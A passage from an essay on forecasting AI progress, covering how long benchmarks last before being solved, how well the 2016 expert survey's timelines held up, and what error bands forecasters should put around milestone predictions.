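Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a model that makes this explicit. It puts about 40 benchmarks on one scale by giving each AI model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Scores follow an S-curve as capability passes difficulty. If the curve is logistic and runs from 0% to 100%, a model scores 90% when its capability exceeds the difficulty by ln 9, or 2.2, divided by the slope. The arrival time is then

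(difficulty + 2.2 ÷ slope − best capability at release) ÷ pace of progress.

A benchmark's lifetime depends on how far AI is from solving it at release and how fast AI then improves. Designers can't control the state of AI at release, but they can choose how hard to make the test, and they have made newer tests harder for the models of the day. The best model scored 39% on GPQA at its release in 2023, under 10% on Humanity's Last Exam and under 5% on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025, and under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. If designers make tests harder in step with faster progress, lifetimes will stay about the same and hide the acceleration. If they then misjudge how hard to make a test, lifetimes will change abruptly for a reason that has little to do with AI.

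A benchmark's release date can affect how long it takes to fall more than anything about its questions. ARC-AGI-1 and GPQA Diamond fell to the same model in the same month, so in one sense they turned out to be about equally hard. But ARC-AGI-1 took 61 months to fall and GPQA Diamond took 13, because ARC-AGI-1 came out four years earlier.

The pace of progress, the denominator, has changed too. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with six points a year for non-reasoning models. A benchmark 21 points out of reach would last 42 months at the slower pace and 18 months at the faster one. If half of a set of equally hard benchmarks faced the slower pace and half the faster one, the difference in pace alone would produce a σ of about 0.42, most of the 0.52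 in the fit.

So a large part of the fitted spread may come from mixing two periods, though the evidence from the twelve benchmarks is conflicting. The exponential fit shows no acceleration, with one arrival for every 40 months of waiting among the four oldest benchmarks and one for every 45 among the eight newest. The Kaplan–Meier medians are about 40 months for the old group and 20 for the new one. The two methods disagree because the exponential fit includes a benchmark's first year as a full year in which it could have fallen, and no benchmark in either group fell that early. The Kaplan–Meier result is more believable because the exponential fits worst, but the 20-month median depends on only three arrivals.

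Anyone estimating how long a benchmark released today will last has to choose between a set of twelve benchmarks, some of which fell at an outdated pace, and a set of eight, most of which have not yet fallen.

### Whose median does the spread belong to?

The fitted multiples describe how benchmarks vary around their group's median. They apply directly when a forecaster uses the group's median of 29 months for a new benchmark of the same general type and knows nothing special about it. Uncertainty about that median widens the band slightly, to between about half and double the median. If the pace of progress and authors' habits didn't change, the early case would come 14 months after release and the late case 57 months after.

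A forecaster who gives each benchmark its own median needs a different band, based on the spread of the outcome ratio. A good forecaster can make that spread much narrower than the spread of the arrival times. Correct forecasts of 61 months for ARC-AGI-1 and 13 months for GPQA Diamond would both have had an outcome ratio of 1, even though ARC-AGI-1 lasted almost five times as long.

A forecaster's own errors widen the 80% band. If someone's medians are randomly either double or half the group's median, these errors add to the natural variation and raise σ from 0.52 to about 0.86. The 80% band then runs from roughly a third of the stated median to three times the stated median.

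For broader milestones, such as AI that matches top human experts, the median comes from a model or a judgment. Nobody has measured the typical error of that model or judgment, and the 0.52 from benchmarks gives no information about it.

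## Testing the multiples on the 2016 survey of AI researchers

The benchmark record has arrival times but no forecasts to divide them by. In a 2016 survey, machine learning researchers gave median forecasts for 32 specific tasks, along with their own early and late cases. Most of those tasks should have become possible by now, so we also have arrival times and can compare the clinical multiples with the experts' own ranges on the same tasks.

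### The tasks and the forecasts

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 researchers, conducted between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Respondents forecast when AI would be able to do tasks ranging from winning at Angry Birds to writing a bestseller. Each saw four tasks at random, so some tasks had as few as 24 respondents. As in the 2023 survey, some respondents gave years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and others gave probabilities for fixed years (10, 20 and 50 years ahead). Because this split the respondents for each task, a typical median for one task and one wording may come from fewer than 25 people.

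AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers to both versions. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of choosing to. This makes the forecasts hard to check, because a task may be feasible even if no lab has tried it. A later survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked when milestones would be "achieved and made public".

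The experts' ranges were narrow. Their early case was typically 0.5 times the median and their late case 1.9 times, so their 80% range was about as wide as the clinical rule's 50% range. None of the 32 late cases reached three times the median, and only one early case was below a quarter of it.

### Levermore's score in 2023

Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Since "feasible" allows a year for the work, Levermore compared what labs had publicly achieved by February 2023 with the forecasts for five and a half years. By this standard, 10 tasks had become feasible, and the experts had expected about nine. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better). Multiplying every forecast time by 1.5 would have raised the score to 0.27 (0.26 in Levermore's summary), and dividing every time by 1.5 would have raised it to 0.29.

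Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well, but their score is less impressive than it looks because giving every task a 30% chance would have scored about 0.215.

Levermore also rounded each probability down to the nearest one the experts had stated. If the experts gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, Levermore used 10% at five and a half years, although a smooth curve through those points gives 26%. This put 24 of the 32 tasks at 10%. The six of those 24 that had been achieved account for more than 70% of the total penalty.

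Interpolating between the experts' answers instead of rounding gives a slightly worse score, 0.22, although Levermore thought that rounding penalised the experts unfairly. The score is worse because interpolation also raises the probabilities of tasks that hadn't been achieved. Multiplying the forecast times by 1.5 gives a score of 0.24, and dividing them by 1.5 gives 0.26, so the original medians still do best, but by a smaller margin than with rounding.

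A single verdict can affect the score as much as these corrections. Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, an earlier version of the same post, gave a score of 0.19. Levermore then changed two verdicts, on StarCraft and on explaining moves in games. The StarCraft forecast was 50%, which scores the same either way, so the whole change in the score came from the verdict on explaining moves.

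### The record in December 2026

By mid-2026, 28 of the 32 median dates had passed. Nobody seems to have published a full rescoring, so the later verdicts in this table are judgments and could reasonably be disputed. The achievement dates come mostly from developers' announcements, and the outcome ratios are measured from the end of May 2016.

| Task | 10%, 50%, 90% (years) | Verdict | First shown | Outcome ratio |
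|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 1, 3, 5.5 | Achieved | July 2019 (Pluribus) | 1.0 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2, 4, 6 | Not achieved | | Over 2.6 |
| Group images of unfamiliar kinds of object | 2, 4.5, 6.5 | Achieved | About 2020 | About 0.8 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2, 5, 10 | Disputed | October 2019 (AlphaStar) | 0.7 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 2, 5, 10 | Not achieved | | Over 2.1 |
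| Learn to sort very long lists | 3, 5, 10 | Disputed | 2020 | 0.8 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 3, 5, 10 | Achieved | December 2021 (WebGPT) | 1.1 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2, 5.5, 10 | Not achieved | | Over 1.9 |
| Run a bank's phone service | 3, 6, 10 | Disputed | After February 2023 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 3, 7, 15 | Achieved | March 2023 (GPT-4) | 1.0 |
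| Write a high-scoring school history essay | 2, 7, 15 | Achieved | March 2023 (GPT-4) | 1.0 |
| Recognise an object after seeing one picture | 4.5, 8, 20 | Disputed | After February 2023 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Beat the best Go players after a human amount of practice | 3.5, 8.5, 19.5 | Not achieved | | Over 1.2 |
| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films | 5, 10, 15 | Disputed | After February 2023 | 0.7 to 1.05 |
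| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 5, 10, 20 | Achieved | March 2020 (NeRF) | 0.4 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 5, 10, 20 | Achieved | September 2022 (Whisper) | 0.6 |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 5, 10, 15 | Disputed | After February 2023 | 0.7 to 1.05 |
| Play a random computer game after ten minutes' practice | 5, 10, 15 | Disputed | After February 2023 | 0.7 to 1.05 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 5, 10, 15 | Disputed | March 2020 (Agent57) | 0.4 |
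| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | 5, 10, 20 | Achieved | April 2026 | 1.0 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 5, 10, 15 | Not achieved | | Over 1.05 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 3, 10, 20 | Disputed | August 2021 (Codex) | 0.5 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 5, 10, 15 | Achieved | December 2021 (WebGPT) | 0.6 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 4, 10, 17.5 | Achieved | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 0.7 |
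| Compose a US Top 40 song | 5, 10, 20 | Disputed | After February 2023 | 0.7 to 1.05 |
| Imitate a new song by a particular artist | 5, 10, 20 | Disputed | After February 2023 | 0.7 to 1.05 |
| Explain its moves in any game | 5, 10, 15 | Disputed | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 0.7 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 5, 10, 20 | Disputed | After February 2023 | 0.7 to 1.05 |
| Translate a newly discovered language | 10, 20, 50 | Disputed | After February 2023 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
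| Write a New York Times bestseller | 10, 30, 50 | Not achieved | | Over 0.35 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 15, 35, 55 | Achieved | November 2025 (DeepSeekMath-V2) | 0.27 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 10, 50, 90 | Disputed | September 2026 | 0.21 |

That makes 11 tasks achieved, 15 disputed and six not achieved. Many of the disputes are about wording. AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of StarCraft players but not the best, and it didn't play from video as the task required. Agent57 beat the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 Atari games, but that set doesn't include every Atari game. Codex could write a sorting algorithm, but its training data included many, and the task allows only a specification and some examples.

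Nine disputed tasks have no clear completion date. Levermore had found no public demonstration of them by February 2023, and newer systems can do something close to each, so their ratios cover the period from then until December 2026. Failure is also hard to establish. No leading lab seems to have seriously tried Angry Birds, for example, though it looks suited to current methods and the experts gave it a 90% chance within six years.

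The experts' median forecast of ten years for the running task was almost exactly right, though a year before it fell due it would have looked much too short. Mukherjee's *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (2026) reports that 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025 and only six finished. All six took more than two and a half hours. A year later, a robot finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). At that pace it would run 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than any human has. Robots had also beaten Usain Bolt's 100-metre time by August, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026).

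### Four long medians

Four tasks had medians of 20 years or more. They are the best test of the early case because a quarter of each median is at least five years, which is long enough to measure arrival times. The table gives each candidate early case in years after the survey.

| Task | Experts' 10% | Quarter of median | Sixth of median | Half of median | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 10 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 25 | 10.3, disputed |
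| Putnam | 15 | 8.75 | 5.8 | 17.5 | 9.5 |
| Bestseller | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 15 | Not by 10.5 |
| New language | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 10 | 6.7 to 10.5, disputed |

The Putnam is a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best human score was 90. The model's result came five and a half years before the experts' early case and only nine months after the early case under the clinical rule.

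The theorem task is harder to judge. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is clearly publishable in a top journal, but the task also requires the system to choose its own theorems and prove them routinely. If the proof counts, AI achieved the task shortly after the experts' early case and about two years before a quarter of the median forecast time had passed.

At ten years, the expected number of feasible tasks out of these four was about 0.3 under the experts' ranges and 0.6 under the clinical rule. The actual number was between one and three. This count includes all four tasks, so it isn't biased towards the ones that came early.

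Newer forecasts for theorem proving were shorter but no more accurate. The combined median in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey was 22 years. If the task arrived in September 2026, it took about three years, which gives an outcome ratio of 0.13. The same respondents gave 27 years for solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. For the 32 tasks that also appeared in the 2022 survey, the median dates moved only one year earlier on average.

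### Comparing four bands

Four candidate bands use the experts' medians:

- the experts' own 80% ranges
- a quarter to three times the median
- a sixth to four times the median, from the original Sydney rule
- half to double the median, treated as an 80% range

The two clinical bands also put 25% at half the median and 75% at double. A log-normal curve joins each pair of neighbouring points.

The lenient score counts disputed tasks as achieved and treats a task as feasible up to a year before its first demonstration. The strict score counts only undisputed tasks, starting from the date of the demonstration. At the five-year check, nine tasks had become feasible by the lenient score and three by the strict score. At ten years the counts were 26 and 11, and the lenient count could still rise until mid-2027.

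| Band | 5 years, lenient | 5 years, strict | 10 years, lenient | 10 years, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' own ranges | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| A quarter to three | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| A sixth to four | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Half to double | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

At five years, the bands score the same on the lenient measure, and the narrow bands score better on the strict one. At ten years, the two clinical bands score better on both measures. Averaged over both dates, the clinical bands are better by 0.01 to 0.02.

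Fifteen tasks had a median of exactly ten years. Every band gives these tasks a 50% chance of being feasible by ten years, so the bands' forecasts for them differ only at the five-year check, where the half-to-double band gives each task 10% and the clinical bands give it 25%. The clinical bands score better on these fifteen if at least three had become feasible within five years. Four had by a lenient count and one by a strict count, so the result depends on a few arguable verdicts.

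At ten years, the wider bands gain from surprises in both directions. The experts were almost certain that AI would have mastered Angry Birds and gave the Putnam only a 3% chance. The quarter-to-three band gives 84% for Angry Birds and 12% for the Putnam. If a lab had been able to master Angry Birds and the Go task, the clinical bands would still lead on the lenient score, but by less.

At ten years, all four bands scored worse than the 0.25 that would have come from giving every task a 50% chance. No choice of multiples could have fixed this, because the experts' medians were too poor a guide to the order in which AI would become able to do the tasks.

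The data provide little evidence about the late end. Three times the median has passed for only one task, poker, which arrived on time. Twice the median has passed for seven tasks. At that point, two were still unachieved on the lenient reading and four on the strict one, compared with about two expected under the clinical rule and fewer than one under the half-to-double band. The experts' own late cases did worse. Nine had passed by mid-2026, and at least three of those tasks were still unachieved, when about one should have been.

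The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. The interpolated probabilities from people who gave years add up to 19 tasks feasible after ten years, while the probabilities from people who were given fixed years add up to 13. The first group's ten-year forecasts score 0.33 on the strict reading and 0.30 on the lenient one, and the second group's score 0.25 and 0.37. Which wording produced better forecasts therefore depends on how strictly we judge the outcomes.

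### Recalibrating the medians and then the multiples

As with other biased forecasts, the first step is to correct the medians, here by multiplying them by the median outcome ratio with outstanding tasks included. Dividing past arrival times by the corrected medians gives new ratios, and the 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% points of these ratios are the new multiples.

On the lenient reading, the Kaplan–Meier method gives a median outcome ratio between 0.7 and 1.0, depending on when the undated tasks arrived. The 10% point is about 0.38 times the stated median. Dividing this by a median correction of 0.85, the middle of the 0.7 to 1.0 range, gives an early multiple of about 0.45, close to the 0.52 in the benchmark record. The late multiple can't be estimated because about 14% of the tasks are still outstanding at the end of the curve. On the strict reading, the curve never reaches 50%, so even the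 median correction is unknown. The strict correction would probably lengthen the forecasts, whereas the lenient one shortens them.

The next step is to test the correction on tasks that were not used to estimate it. Choosing those tasks at random would make the test too easy, because similar tasks would fall on both sides of the split. Levermore noticed that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding and slower in games and robotics, which suggests dividing the tasks along those lines for a harder test.

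Ten of the tasks involve playing games or controlling robots. On the lenient reading, the correction estimated from the other 22 is roughly 0.8. Applying it with the quarter-to-three band improves the ten-year Brier score on those 22 tasks from 0.26 to 0.19, but worsens the score on the game and robot tasks from 0.32 to 0.35. All five tasks that are overdue on the lenient reading are game or robot tasks, so shortening their medians worsens forecasts that were already too early. A forecaster should apply a correction only to milestones similar to those it was estimated from.

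Corrections can also change quickly as results come in. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as their scenario had predicted. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate was 75%. A wait that the scenario put at one year would take about 18 months at the first pace and 16 at the second.

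Todd found a different bias in the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, it would have worked well to assume that anything they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months. That range runs from one to three times the stated time, with no allowance for early arrival. It suits forecasters who usually predict dates that are too early, but it would have failed badly for superforecasters.

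### Repeated training runs

Calibration is much easier when the same process can be run many times. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models with identical settings but different random starting points. Each model eventually learned induction, which means continuing a pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text. A simpler internal mechanism always formed first, and Howe used its appearance to forecast when the model would learn induction.

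The ranges came from split-conformal prediction, which sets a range from past errors without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. The forecaster makes predictions for n past cases, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, ignoring sign, and uses the error at position (n + 1) × 90%, rounded up, as the half-width of a 90% range. With 15 past cases, the half-width is the largest error. If the next case comes from the same process as the past ones, the range contains it at least 90% of the time on average.

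Howe used 15 runs to set the ranges and the other 15 to test them. The ranges were 300 training steps wide, induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 steps, and all 15 test runs fell inside. With true 90% coverage, a perfect result would happen about one time in five, so this doesn't show that the ranges were too wide. Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tried it on a wider model, where it covered all 10 runs, and on a new artificial language, where it covered 9 of 10.

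The rule allowed a fixed number of steps between the warning and induction. Halving the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) made that gap about 2.3 times as long, which broke the rule, but the gap stayed a similar fraction of the total time. A band from 1.11 to 1.36 times the time of the warning covered all five runs in a test with a learning rate Howe hadn't tried before. This is good evidence for multiplying rather than adding when the pace of progress may change, although it comes from one capability in very small models.

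The 2016 survey can't support the same method. A conformal 80% range from 32 cases needs the 27th smallest error, and AI has achieved only 26 of the tasks, even on the lenient reading. If it never achieves the other six, the range has no upper limit. There is also only one history of AI, so the range can't be tested on another. Howe could start another training run with a known and nearly constant process, but the next ten years of AI will have different methods, budgets and laws.

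### One driver behind many milestones

The survey arguably contains far fewer than 32 independent cases. Language models account for nine of the tasks that have arrived, including both mathematical ones. If language models had come five years later, most of those nine would probably have been late together.

Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between cases. Nobody has measured ρ for these tasks, but even a modest 0.2 would make 32 tasks equivalent to about four independent ones. The standard error on a coverage of 80% would then be about 19 percentage points instead of seven, and the 0.01 or 0.02 by which the clinical bands beat the experts' ranges would be very weak evidence that the bands are better.

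Dependence doesn't bias the comparison in favour of any band, and some of the shared luck cancels because all four bands are tested on the same outcomes. But dependence makes the spread within one survey a poor measure of the risk that every median is wrong in the same direction. A forecaster needs results from surveys in several periods to estimate that risk. Asking the 2016 respondents about 100 more tasks would have helped much less.

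The forecast for a single milestone is affected by both the shared error and its own, so its band has to allow for both. Multiples estimated only from differences between tasks in one survey miss the shared error, so they will probably be too narrow.

### From narrow tasks to general AI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, raises the more basic problem that no forecasts of general AI have resolved, and that people who are well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions may be poorly calibrated on long-term, vague ones. The review cites an earlier analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts resembled both non-experts' forecasts and past forecasts that had failed.

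The 2016 results partly support this worry. The typical outcome ratio was between 0.7 and 1.0 on the lenient reading, but the two mathematical tasks, with medians of 35 and 50 years, had ratios of 0.27 and 0.21. Multiples that fit the short forecasts would have fit the long ones poorly. Vagueness was also a problem, since almost half of the outcomes are still disputed even though respondents had a fairly precise description of each task.

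Still, a forecaster who has to give a range for general AI can start from the record on narrow tasks, which is better than no record. The spread of errors in that record makes most sense as a minimum width for the range, because general AI adds uncertainty about what counts as arrival and which abilities will come last. There is no obvious reason for these uncertainties to cancel the errors that forecasters already make on simpler tasks.

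The same survey has forecasts for milestones between the two. The median forecast was 10 years until machines could replace truck drivers, 13.5 for retail salespeople, 30 for surgeons and 50 for AI researchers. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median was 40 years and the experts' early case was 15. The clinical early case for that milestone, a quarter of 40 years, passed in mid-2026 without such machines arriving, which should happen nine times out of ten under the rule. The median date for retail salespeople is late 2029, when the forecasts can be tested on a whole job rather than a single task.
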